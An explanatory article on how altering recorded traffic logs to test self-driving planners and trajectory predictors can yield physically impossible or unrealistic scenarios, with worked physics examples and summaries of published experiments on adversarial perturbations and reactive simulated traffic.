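# Distribution shift in simulated traffic: why perturbing logged driving trajectories can produce unrealistic scenarios

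## Testing self-driving systems on altered recordings of traffic

Companies and researchers test self-driving software in simulation as well as on the road. Simulation is cheap, crashes injure nobody, and engineers can rerun the same situation after changing the software. Many simulations begin as recordings of real traffic. Because most recorded traffic is uneventful, testers often change how the other vehicles move to make the situation dangerous, then check whether the software handles it. The altered vehicles may move in ways that no real driver or vehicle does. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of difference between the data a system encounters in one setting and in another *distribution shift*, and it makes the test results hard to interpret.

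### What a log holds, and how testers use it

Engineers call a recording of traffic a log. It holds the positions, headings and speeds of all the road users around the recording car over several seconds, and a map of the lanes and road edges. Software has already turned the raw sensor data, such as camera images, into boxes that move across the map. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and Sax, 2024) lists public datasets with 2 to 25 snapshots a second. A typical one is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition in simulating traffic that uses this dataset. Each window of recorded traffic in the competition has 11 snapshots of the past (1.1 seconds) and 80 of the future (8 seconds), and entrants had to simulate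 up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians per window. A window used as a test case is called a scenario, and it consists of a map, a short past and a future trajectory for every road user.

Testers run two kinds of software on these windows. A trajectory predictor uses the recent motion of other road users to forecast where they will go. A planner chooses the path and speed of the ego vehicle, the vehicle that the system under test drives.

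In an open-loop test, the software's output doesn't affect the scene. The predictor or planner receives the recorded past and produces a trajectory, which the tester compares with the recorded future, often by average distance in metres. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle follows its plan for a fraction of a second, the simulator advances the scene, and the planner plans again from the vehicle's new position. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test scores a planner in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that result from its own plans.

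Open-loop distance error can be a poor guide to how well a planner drives in closed loop. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and found no significant relation between distance error and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36). An open-loop score that penalises collisions and leaving the road was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90, though over only eight planners.

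A closed-loop test needs a way to control the other road users. The simplest is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. This works as long as the ego vehicle stays close to where the recording car was at each moment. If it brakes a little earlier than the recording car did, the car behind drives through the ego vehicle, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

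Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often replayed traffic causes collisions that are not the planner's fault. They ran four planners through the same scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that follow their recorded paths but brake when something blocks them. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. In 195 of 656 paired episodes the collision was not the planner's fault, and nearly all of these were replayed cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind. With reactive traffic the 195 fell to 9, so replay can cause such collisions even when no trajectory has been altered. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change small enough to be noise. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. It may not, since Montali and colleagues describe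 simple rule-following cars as too accommodating, though they also describe replayed cars as far too aggressive.

### Why testers alter logs, and how

Driving logs contain very few dangerous situations. Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for unusual and difficult situations in eleven categories, including construction zones, debris and cut-ins (another car moving into the ego vehicle's lane) (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out most of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original total.

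Crashes are much rarer than these hard situations. Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers on the kinds of streets where its cars operate is 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. The Open Motion Dataset comes from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, that is about 14,000 miles, in which an average driver would have about 0.05 injury crashes. The expected number in the recordings is somewhat higher because the recording car also sees other people's crashes, but the dataset will not contain the thousands of collisions a tester may want.

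Dataset builders sometimes compensate for the rarity of unusual behaviour by over-sampling it. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) points out that Argoverse 2, a public collection of more than 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, does this. Over-sampling helps testers a little, but it also means that a dataset built this way is not a neutral sample of traffic.

Testers therefore alter recordings to create dangerous situations. The crudest method is random perturbation, which adds noise to the recorded positions or speeds of some vehicles without taking the planner's behavior into account. Harmless traffic usually stays harmless after a little noise is added, so most draws yield nothing of interest. Even small noise can also imply accelerations that no car reaches.

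The commoner method is to let a search choose the perturbation. The tester writes down a score for how close the planner comes to failing and has an optimiser look for the trajectories that make it worst. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, write the problem as

min over Y of L(Y, Y_plan), where Y_plan = f(Y, M).

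Here Y is the future trajectories of all the other vehicles, M is the map, and f is the planner, which responds to Y with its own trajectory Y_plan. The loss L gets smaller as another vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle. The formula alone does not keep Y plausible, so every method adds something meant to do that. An early method, *AdvSim* (2021), changes the motion of a few nearby vehicles and moves each result back into a set of physically possible trajectories. For one planner trained to imitate human driving, this raised the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds from 20.4% to 25.2%.

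Test designers also choose what information the adversarial car can use. *RCG* (2025) lets the perturbation depend on the original scene and on how the ego vehicle drove in earlier runs, but not on the path the ego vehicle is about to take. Without this restriction, the adversarial car can steer toward a spot that no human driver could have known to aim for.

A third method is to discard the recorded future and sample a new one from a learned traffic model, a generative model trained on many logs. The samples tend to look like ordinary traffic, as intended, but Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SaFeR* that such models under-represent dangerous events because the logs do. Much recent work therefore combines a learned model with a search, either by searching among the model's outputs or by biasing the sampling towards collisions.

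### The distribution that logs come from

All three methods start from real traffic, and the question is whether their results still belong to it. Probability gives a way to say this exactly. Let X be the past motion of everyone in the scene, M the map, and Y the joint future, meaning the trajectories of all road users taken together. The data distribution is then

p(Y | X, M),

the probability distribution of joint futures in real traffic, given that past and that map. Nobody has a formula for it. What people have is samples, since each log shows one Y that did follow from its X. A learned traffic model is an estimate of p, which Rempe and colleagues mark with a subscript for the model's parameters, and the estimate can be wrong in places where p is not.

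A sample is off-distribution when it and the trajectories close to it have negligible total probability under p, meaning that real traffic practically never produces anything like it from the same situation. The definition includes nearby trajectories because positions are continuous, so any single exact trajectory has probability zero.

The words "from here" are needed because p is conditional on the current situation. Braking to a standstill is ordinary at a red light but very strange on an empty motorway. Y is also joint, so it covers the movements of all the cars together. In the replay collisions above, every replayed car moves exactly as a real car once did, so each trajectory is realistic on its own. The combination is off-distribution because real drivers seldom hit a car that has been slowing down in front of them.

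Injury crashes are rare but do happen, so a simulated scenario that contains one is not necessarily off-distribution. Counting examples in the logs cannot separate rare events from impossible ones. A dataset with an expected 0.05 injury crashes will most likely contain no example of a given real type of crash, and so will look the same as it does for a type that cannot occur. Any method that judges plausibility by resemblance to the logs has the same limitation.

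Testers of trajectory predictors usually alter the past part of a recording, because that is the predictor's input. The definition still applies if we move the starting point to just before the altered seconds, so that they become Y.

### Feasible, realistic, solvable

Papers use "realism" to mean different things. *CCFM* (2026) reports a single "Realism Score" that combines how often vehicles leave the road with how closely their accelerations match recorded ones. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) treats resemblance to real logs and physical plausibility separately, and counts a scene as valid only if nobody collides or leaves the road and every vehicle stays within its physical limits. Cui and colleagues want a test scenario to be dangerous but escapable by a competent driver, with motion that looks human.

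A trajectory is *feasible* if a real vehicle could follow it within its acceleration and steering limits. It is *realistic* if it is feasible and typical of how people drive in that situation, including how they respond to one another. A scenario is *solvable* if the self-driving vehicle has at least one trajectory that avoids the collision.

In one example, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway. In the log, a car in the next lane, travelling at 22 m/s, cuts in 40 m ahead, taking four seconds to change lanes. The ego vehicle slows gently and there is no incident. The logged version has all three properties.

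If a perturbation shortens the lane change from four seconds to one, the car must still move 3.5 m sideways and finish with no sideways speed. The gentlest way to do that is to accelerate sideways for half the time and decelerate for the other half, which takes 4 × 3.5 / 1² = 14 m/s². The original four-second version needs only 0.9 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide about 10 m/s², so the one-second motion is infeasible and therefore unrealistic, although the scenario remains easily solvable, with 40 m of room and a closing speed of 3 m/s.

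In another version, the car cuts in over four seconds, as before. Each time the ego vehicle moves left to overtake, the car moves left too, and when the ego vehicle moves back, the car also moves back. Any vehicle can make these maneuvers, and the ego vehicle can stay safe by dropping back. Each lane change would look ordinary in a log, but the scenario is unrealistic because people do not keep changing lanes to match the vehicle behind them.

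The last version fails only on solvability. The other car is just 6 m ahead of the ego vehicle when a ladder falls off the van in front of it. Its driver brakes at 6.5 m/s² and swerves into the ego vehicle's lane within two seconds. A lorry blocks the lane to the ego vehicle's left, and a barrier runs along its right. If the ego vehicle can brake no harder than 6.5 m/s², the closing speed stays at 3 m/s even if it brakes immediately, and the 6 m gap closes in two seconds. Real drivers do swerve like this, though rarely. If the log records road users but not ladders, the driver would appear to swerve for no reason, so a real event could look unrealistic. *FREA* (2024) warns that a search for maximum danger tends to end in unavoidable collisions like this one.

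In practice, solvability depends on who is supposed to do the solving, though it sounds like the most precise of the three. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) offers a test that a computer can apply to the last two seconds before impact. A collision counts as avoidable if at some instant the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side, or had more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, v²/(2a) + 1.5 m, with a = 6.5 m/s². At 25 m/s that distance is 49.6 m. The formula leaves out the speed of the car in front, which matters greatly for cut-ins. If a planner at that speed ignores the harmless recorded cut-in and runs into the other car at a closing speed of 3 m/s, the gap two seconds before impact is 6 m. Without room at the side, the test classes the crash as unavoidable, although mild braking at 0.75 m/s² would have prevented it. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as weak evidence.

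In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard, which is whether a careful and competent human driver would have avoided the collision. Their main model of such a driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Under that model, 88.7% of the collisions their method generated were avoidable. Of the same collisions, 79.7% were avoidable under a Japanese model of the competent driver, and 97.1% under a set of safe-distance rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. 73.8% were avoidable under all three.

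The solvability check does not apply to a trajectory predictor, because a predictor does not control a vehicle. A bad forecast on an altered log still needs the other two checks.

A crash count combines the collisions from all these versions. If a planner hits the car that jumps lanes in one second, it has failed in a situation it will never meet on the road. If it hits the car that shadows its every move, it may have a real weakness, but one that traffic will rarely expose. If it hits the swerving car, so would any other planner. Each of these collisions counts the same as a crash in an everyday motorway cut-in that an attentive driver would handle safely, so a tester can't judge from the count alone how the system will behave on the road.

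## Why small changes to a trajectory leave the range of real driving

The unrealistic cut-ins described above involve large changes, such as completing a lane change in a quarter of the time. A change of a few centimetres can also put a trajectory outside the data distribution. This happens for four largely separate reasons, so a method that deals with one may still fail on another.

### Position noise turns into acceleration

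Testers usually have to work out accelerations from the recorded positions. If x(t) is a car's position along the road and dt is the time between snapshots, the usual estimate is

a(t) = [x(t + dt) − 2x(t) + x(t − dt)] / dt².

Suppose a tester adds an independent random error with standard deviation s to every position. The variances of independent errors add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient, so the error in the bracket has variance (1² + 2² + 1²)s² = 6s². The acceleration error therefore has a standard deviation of

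√6 · s / dt².

With s = 0.1 m and ten snapshots a second, the acceleration noise is 24.5 m/s², about two and a half times what ordinary tyres can provide. A car cruising at constant speed would appear to exceed 10 m/s² in about two thirds of the snapshots. With two snapshots a second, as in the public dataset nuScenes, the same position noise adds only about 1 m/s², roughly what a light press on the pedal produces. A car can easily drift 10 cm from its expected position in half a second, but it cannot jump 10 cm in a tenth of a second and jump back in the next. To keep the acceleration noise to 1 m/s² at ten snapshots a second, the tester would have to limit the position noise to about 4 mm.

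The size of a perturbation in metres is a poor guide to whether a car could follow the perturbed trajectory. If a car drifts smoothly between 1 m ahead of its recorded position and 1 m behind it over an eight-second cycle, the extra acceleration peaks at about 0.6 m/s². If successive positions alternate between 1 cm ahead and 1 cm behind, the extra acceleration is 4 m/s². Limiting displacement does not prevent this jitter. When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) let a search move recorded positions by up to 0.9 m, the resulting positions implied average accelerations above 30 m/s².

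Position noise also distorts headings. At 10 m/s a car moves 1 m between snapshots, so 0.1 m of sideways noise changes its apparent direction of travel by about 8 degrees from one snapshot to the next. At walking pace, the same noise can make the car appear to face almost any direction.

The original recordings contain noise too. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) estimates this noise in three public datasets. For a car 20 m from the recording vehicle, the estimates imply an error along the line of sight of about 3 cm in the Waymo data, 8 cm in Argoverse 2 and 24 cm in the older Argoverse 1. Even 3 cm would produce about 8 m/s² of acceleration noise if the errors were independent from one snapshot to the next, as Yao's model assumes. Tracking errors usually persist for several snapshots, so the true figure is probably lower.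 Still, a tester who computes accelerations directly from recorded positions may wrongly conclude that real driving is physically impossible.

Yao smooths each vehicle's trajectory, then rejects it if the smoothed path lies more than 2 m from a recorded position, or if the vehicle accelerates at more than 6 m/s² or brakes at more than 10 m/s². Among five-second trajectories, this check rejected 6.81% in Argoverse 1, 0.86% in Argoverse 2 and 0.05% in the Waymo data. Some of the rejected trajectories came from software that had confused one vehicle with another. So a few logs contain impossible motion before anyone perturbs them.

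### Real trajectories vary in only a few ways

Eight seconds of motion recorded ten times a second is 80 positions, or 160 coordinates. Random noise changes each coordinate independently. A driver can't vary them independently, because a car's position at one moment largely determines where it can be a tenth of a second later.

In *MotionDiffuser*, Jiang, Cornman and colleagues (2023) measured how many independent ways real trajectories vary. They shifted and rotated 100,000 trajectories from the Waymo data so that all began at the same point with the same heading. They then applied principal component analysis, which treats each trajectory as a point in a 160-dimensional space and finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along them. The first three directions accounted for 99.7% of the variation. With the first ten, they could reconstruct the trajectories with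 an average error of 6 cm per position.

Independent noise of equal size in all 160 numbers has the same variance in every direction of that space, so on average the ten directions that describe real motion contain 10/160, or about 6%, of the noise's squared length. For Gaussian noise, the chance that even half of the squared length falls in those ten directions is about 3 in 10¹⁸, so random noise will almost never produce a plausible new manoeuvre.

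If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the part outside the ten directions displaces each position by about 12 cm on average, only twice the 6 cm that the ten directions miss in real trajectories. But the noise puts an equal amount of variation into all 150 remaining directions, whereas in real motion each further direction carries no more variation than the one before it. According to Jiang and colleagues, the later directions represent high-frequency detail, some of which may itself be measurement noise. Fast wobbles of this kind produce the impossible accelerations.

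Yao reached a similar count by instead fitting each trajectory with a polynomial in time. A polynomial of degree 6 needs 12 numbers once its starting point is fixed. It matched eight-second vehicle trajectories in the Waymo data with an average error of 3.7 cm lengthwise and 1.6 cm sideways. For the other road users, the best degree under a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters was never above 6, even for nine-second trajectories.

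Ten or twelve components is a rough figure, though, and a small number of components can explain most of the variation yet still reproduce trajectories poorly. Most of the variation between trajectories comes from how far the cars travel. One car may cover 150 m while another stands still, so a 2 m error in a turn makes up very little of the total. Guillen-Perez (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, first used six components, which covered more than 95% of the variation, and got trajectories that cut corners in roundabouts and sharp left turns. Using twelve reduced the position error at complex intersections by 15%, but some paths still crossed ground where cars cannot drive.

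A trajectory that stays within the ten directions can still be unrealistic. At a T-junction, for example, the average of a left turn and a right turn stays within them but runs straight into the building opposite. Real trajectories occupy a curved region of the space that these directions span. Researchers often call this region the data manifold, and Jiang and colleagues describe noisy trajectories as "clearly off the data manifold".

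A search can also leave this region. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues sampled trajectories for pairs of cars from a learned traffic model, then used a standard optimiser to move the end points to where the recorded cars had finished. The optimised end points were within 10 cm of those positions on average. But for the best of the 64 samples in each scene, the average distance from the recorded motion over the whole trajectory rose from 1.26 m to 4.56 m. The trajectories became less realistic even though the target end points were correct, because the loss covered only the final position.

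### Small changes to the controls add up

Testers can avoid impossible accelerations by perturbing a car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, and letting a simple vehicle model such as the kinematic bicycle model compute the path. Schumann and colleagues do this, letting the search change the acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature of the path by up to 0.05 per metre at each time step, within overall limits. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so on a straight road a change of 0.05 per metre puts the car on a circle of radius 20 m.

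These are ordinary amounts of pedal and steering. The trouble is that their effects accumulate. A constant extra acceleration Δa changes the position after T seconds by

½ · Δa · T².

Adding 2 m/s² of acceleration for six seconds therefore moves the car 36 m ahead of its recorded position and leaves it travelling 12 m/s faster. That may be normal when pulling away from a green light, but not when the light is red or another car was 20 m ahead in the log.

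Steering takes effect even faster. At speed v, an extra curvature Δκ produces a sideways acceleration of v²Δκ, so in time T the car moves sideways by about ½ · v² · Δκ · T². At 10 m/s, an extra curvature of 0.05 per metre moves the car 2.5 m sideways in one second and turns it by nearly 29 degrees. Schumann and colleagues assume a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.7 m wide, which leaves 0.9 m on each side, and the car would cover that distance in 0.6 seconds.

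The sideways acceleration in that example is 5 m/s², which tyres can handle. At 25 m/s the same change in curvature would require 31 m/s², so a fixed limit on curvature changes that works in a town allows impossible cornering on a motorway.

Random changes to the controls move a trajectory less than constant ones because they partly cancel. If the acceleration noise is independent at each snapshot, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and ten snapshots a second, the position after eight seconds is typically off by about 4 m. A constant 1 m/s² moves it by 32 m. A search can change the acceleration in the same direction at every step, so it can reach the larger figure under the same limit.

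Tighter limits on the controls don't solve this neatly, since each position depends on all the controls before it. A limit small enough to keep the car in its lane for eight seconds would rule out almost any change of behaviour in the first second. Schumann and colleagues instead add a penalty on position,

−ln(0.9 − d),

where d is the distance in metres from the recorded trajectory. The penalty grows without bound as d approaches 0.9. They measure d in two ways. One compares each position with where the car was at the same moment, which leaves hardly any room for it to brake or speed up. The other measures the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so that the car can change speed freely, but then it can again drift far ahead or behind. Their trajectories last only about 2.3 seconds, and a constant 2 m/s² already moves a car more than 5 m in that time.

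### The other road users don't respond

A perturbed trajectory can be smooth, stay in its lane and use only gentle controls, and still make the scenario unrealistic because the other vehicles don't react to it. Suppose two cars are travelling 12 m apart at the same speed. A tester makes the leader brake at 3 m/s² for three seconds, while the follower repeats its logged trajectory. The leader would fall ½ · 3 · 3² = 13.5 m behind its recorded position, so the follower hits it after about 2.8 seconds.

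Now suppose the follower has a human driver who reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the leader, until the cars are again travelling at the same speed. The follower slows by the same 9 m/s as the leader, but one second later, so the gap shrinks by 9 m, to an uncomfortably close 3 m, without a crash.

In terms of probability, the joint distribution for two cars is

p(Y₁, Y₂) = p(Y₁) · p(Y₂ | Y₁),

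with the map and the past left out for brevity. The leader's new trajectory Y₁ is quite likely, but the follower's recorded Y₂ is extremely unlikely given that Y₁. The more vehicles there are near the altered one, the more of these conditional terms can go wrong. Suo, Wong and colleagues, in *MIXSIM*, list the results of perturbing trajectories directly: cars that ignore traffic rules, don't react to others, or chase the self-driving vehicle and hit it from behind.

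The obvious remedy is to make the other vehicles reactive, but test results then depend on how those vehicles react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes two kinds of traffic in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners. One is log replay. In the other, cars follow the centre of their lane and use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either, because nuPlan's developers considered their behaviour too hard to model. *Driving is a Game* (2025) adds a third kind of traffic, generated by a model trained on human driving.

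### What learned traffic changed

Lyft's self-driving division ran an early test of learned traffic. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of logs to predict each vehicle's steering and speed one step at a time. In a basic test of reactivity, they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. The moving car always hit it under replay, but avoided it in 97% of scenes with SimNet. When nothing in the scene had been changed, SimNet was less accurate than replay. After five seconds, its vehicles were on average 3 m from their recorded positions, which replay reproduces exactly.

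Bergamini and colleagues then used both kinds of traffic to test a planner trained to imitate human drivers. Rear collisions fell from 60 under replay to 2 with SimNet, but side collisions rose from 4 to 9. Cases of passiveness, in which the planner failed to move when it should have, rose from 32 to 124.

The 58 collisions removed in the first result included real planner mistakes as well as false alarms. Bergamini and colleagues found that some of the rear collisions under replay were false alarms, in which the ego vehicle was slightly slower than the recording car had been. In others, the planner had made a real mistake, such as sitting still at a green light, and the car behind drove into it. With SimNet, the car behind stops, so both kinds of collision disappear. The mistake at the green light then has to show up under passiveness instead.

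This explains only part of the increase, since there were 92 more cases of passiveness and only 60 rear collisions to begin with. The planner did not start at an intersection if the cars around it were standing still, because it had learned to treat their movement as the signal to go. Under replay, those cars set off when they had in the recording and gave the planner that signal, so replay can hide real failures as well as produce false ones.

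The figure of 124 should also be read with some caution. Bergamini and colleagues found that SimNet, which also learned by imitation, has the same fault. At some intersections, the planner may have been waiting for simulated cars that were waiting for it. Human drivers would have set off, and the planner might then have followed.

Rule-based traffic also reacts, so more recent work compares it with learned traffic. Suo and colleagues re-simulated recorded scenes from Argoverse 2 and gave both kinds of vehicle the recorded route. After six seconds, the rule-based vehicles were on average 12.5 m from where the real vehicles ended up, and the learned ones were 5.0 m away.

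The choice of traffic model can change which planner looks better. *CaRL* (2025) reports that in nuPlan's IDM traffic, the best openly available learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 10 points below PDM-Closed, which tries several candidate paths and picks one by fixed rules. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with learned ones and reran the planners. The table gives the closed-loop scores on their set of hard scenarios. The score combines safety, progress and comfort, and higher is better.

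| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | replay of the log | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules with learned adjustments | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| IDM | rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| RasterModel | learned | 52.44 | 51.12 |

In the first row, the ego vehicle repeats what a human driver did in the original traffic, so it should score well in any faithful copy of that traffic. In IDM traffic, it scores below PDM-Closed. This low score reflects the IDM vehicles more than the human's driving, because the human never had to respond to them.

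Peng and colleagues also compared how often vehicles come close to colliding, using time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if they carried on as they were. IDM traffic again differed more from the logs, scoring 0.0615 against 0.0149 for the learned traffic on a scale where zero means that the simulated and recorded distributions are identical. IDM vehicles never left the mapped road, whereas the rate was 4.36% in the logs and 4.79% in the learned traffic. IDM vehicles also collided with the ego vehicle more often than the learned ones did (2.33% against 1.45%), partly because they respond only to what is ahead of them in their own lane and keep going at junctions where a person would give way.

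Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplified traffic, and all three scores for planners that use rules fell, which supports this. The effect on rankings is less general than the table suggests. On a random selection of scenarios, PDM-Closed dropped only from 91.64 to 90.62 and stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, at 88.46. RasterModel, a learned planner, scored slightly lower on both sets.

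The learned traffic may also bias the scores. Planners trained to imitate people may do well among simulated vehicles trained the same way because the two share the same habits, including bad ones, as happened with SimNet. The learned model also controls only some of the vehicles in nuPlan-R. The simulator ranks the vehicles around the ego vehicle by distance, relative speed and difference in heading, gives the model control of those at the top, and replays the logs of the rest. The replayed vehicles probably account for some of the improvement in the human driver's score, since a recorded drive fits best among recorded vehicles. But if a vehicle controlled by the model brakes in front of a replayed one, the replayed one can still drive through it.

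## What happened when tests of trajectory predictors were made physically possible

Trajectory predictors make it easier to isolate the effect of physically impossible motion on a test, because no simulated traffic has to react. The tester alters one car's recorded past motion, gives it to the predictor, and measures how much the forecast error grows. Since 2022, researchers have run this test under increasingly strict physical limits. In one experiment the limits removed 97% of the added error, but in later tests some predictors still failed badly on motion a real car could produce.

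### Two attacks from 2022

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine an attacker who drives near a self-driving car along a path calculated to mislead its predictor. The attack is a threat only if a real car can follow that path. In one example, the attacker drives straight on, the predictor forecasts a lane change, and the self-driving car brakes hard to make room.

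Their search moved the recorded positions directly. It started with a random perturbation and then, up to 100 times, shifted each coordinate slightly in whichever direction would increase the prediction error. No position could move more than 1 m, and speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the test data. If a perturbation broke any of these limits, the search shrank all of it until it fitted.

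Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the average displacement error (the mean distance between forecast and recorded positions) rose by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded half a lane width. On one dataset, the error still rose by 86% when attacks could move each position by no more than 20 cm.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such trajectories could occur in real traffic with reasonable probability, but some of their own results are evidence against this. The cars on the altered trajectories changed acceleration frequently, which the paper describes as rare in normal driving. A simple rule that flagged highly variable acceleration caught 88% of the altered trajectories, though it also flagged 27% of the normal ones.

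One problem is that the limits came from the data. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The limits were also the same for every car, so a car cruising along a straight road was allowed accelerations that appear in the data only because other cars were braking or turning.

Cao and colleagues perturbed acceleration and curvature instead of positions. Because nuScenes has only two snapshots a second, they first used a kinematic bicycle model to fit a denser, drivable trajectory through the recorded positions. They then searched for changes to its acceleration and curvature, penalizing trajectories that exceeded a vehicle's physical limits, strayed more than about 1 m from the recorded positions, or came close to other road users.

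They ran the search in two ways. One fixed the car's state at the start of the recorded past, so its position and speed could differ by the time of the forecast. The other fixed its state at the time of the forecast and changed only how it got there. For comparison, they ran Zhang's method once with its original limits and once with limits taken from real vehicles. The table gives the average displacement error in metres over six-second forecasts for two predictors that also use a map.

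| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Zhang's method, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Zhang's method, real vehicle limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, state at forecast time kept | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| AdvDO, state at start kept | 3.39 | 3.20 |

With vehicle limits, Zhang's method raised the error by only about 3%. AdvDO raised it by 70% or more without breaking the limits, so the predictors don't cope with everything a real car can do. The small rise with Zhang's method may mean that its search was weak. The method shrinks the whole perturbation if any one point breaks a limit, which probably leaves very little once the limits are tight.

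Unrealistic attacks were also worse as training data. Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on attacked trajectories to make it more robust, then measured its miss rate, meaning how often its forecasts were far from the recorded path. On unaltered scenes, the miss rate rose from 28.2% to 37.8% after training on Zhang's attack, and to 35.1% after training on AdvDO's. Under AdvDO's attack, the original model's miss rate was 44.0%. Training on Zhang's attack reduced this only to 42.2%, while training on AdvDO's reduced it to 36.4%.

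### The left-turn experiment

In 2025 Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, mostly based at Delft University of Technology, compared attacks on positions with attacks on controls, using the same recordings. They used 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, a dataset in which 16 people in a driving simulator turned across the path of an oncoming car, either before or after it passed. The oncoming car was the ego vehicle, and the attacks altered the turning car's past trajectory.

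The predictor was Trajectron++, which forecasts a vehicle's controls and calculates its positions from them, so its own forecasts are always drivable. It used the previous 1.2 seconds to forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The group chose a moment when the oncoming car could only just stop before the intersection, so that a wrong forecast would matter.

Every attack kept the past positions within 0.9 m of the recorded ones. The simplest attack moved the positions with no other limit, a second added Zhang's statistical limits, and a third perturbed the controls. The strictest attack also required that the turning car be able to continue close to its recorded path. Its search therefore altered the controls both before and after the forecast time, and used the nearest-point penalty described earlier to keep the future positions close to the path.

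| What the search altered | Average displacement error | Mean acceleration in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.51 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, within statistical limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 1.66 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future path constrained | 0.250 m | 0.90 m/s² |

An average acceleration of 53.4 m/s² over the whole past trajectory is more than five times what ordinary tyres can provide. The average curvature in both position attacks was at least 20 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of 5 cm or less.

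Perturbing controls instead of positions removed about three quarters of the error the attacks added, and constraining the future path as well brought the reduction to 97%. The Delft group concludes that the large drops in performance reported for such attacks were probably caused more by physically impossible inputs than by failures of the predictor. A simple filter on acceleration and steering could detect those inputs on the road.

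The attacks on controls moving the car less is unlikely to explain why they caused smaller errors. In a second set of results from the same experiment, the search tried to maximise the error at the end of the forecast. Perturbing the controls moved the past positions by 0.27 m on average, compared with 0.19 m for perturbing the positions. Yet the average displacement error was 1.06 m for the controls and 3.98 m for the positions.

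The further fall from 1.030 m to 0.250 m is harder to interpret. Constraining the future reduced the largest displacement from 0.84 m to 0.15 m, so much of the improvement may come from the smaller displacement. The search also has to balance prediction error against a displacement penalty that applies well before the car reaches 0.9 m. A stronger search under the same limits might find a result worse than 0.250 m.

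Impossible jumps are effective because predictors can be very sensitive to a car's most recent motion. Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, found that almost all the sensitivity of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer lies in the most recent position and velocity. A much simpler forecaster, which calculates the car's velocity from its last two positions and assumes it stays constant, illustrates the effect. With ten snapshots a second, moving only the last position forward by 0.77 m (the typical largest displacement in the first position attack) adds 7.7 m/s to the apparent speed. The forecast is then 5.8 m too far ahead on average over the next 1.2 seconds. This error is larger than the 4.045 m in the table, even though the forecaster extrapolates reasonably from the positions it receives.

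Some physically impossible tracks are worth testing because a predictor relies on data from the car's sensors and tracking software, which can be wrong. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) describes an attack that places objects near a vehicle so that the predictor receives wrong values for the vehicle's motion. A test with impossible positions may be relevant to that kind of fault, but it can't show what happens when another driver drives unusually.

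### The recorded future stops being the right answer

All these errors are distances from where the car went in the recording. The recording doesn't show what would have followed an altered past. Given an altered past X′ instead of X, a perfect predictor would forecast p(Y | X′, M) instead of p(Y | X, M), and the test would count the difference as error. Cao and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a large change to the past can alter its meaning, so a changed forecast is not necessarily a mistake.

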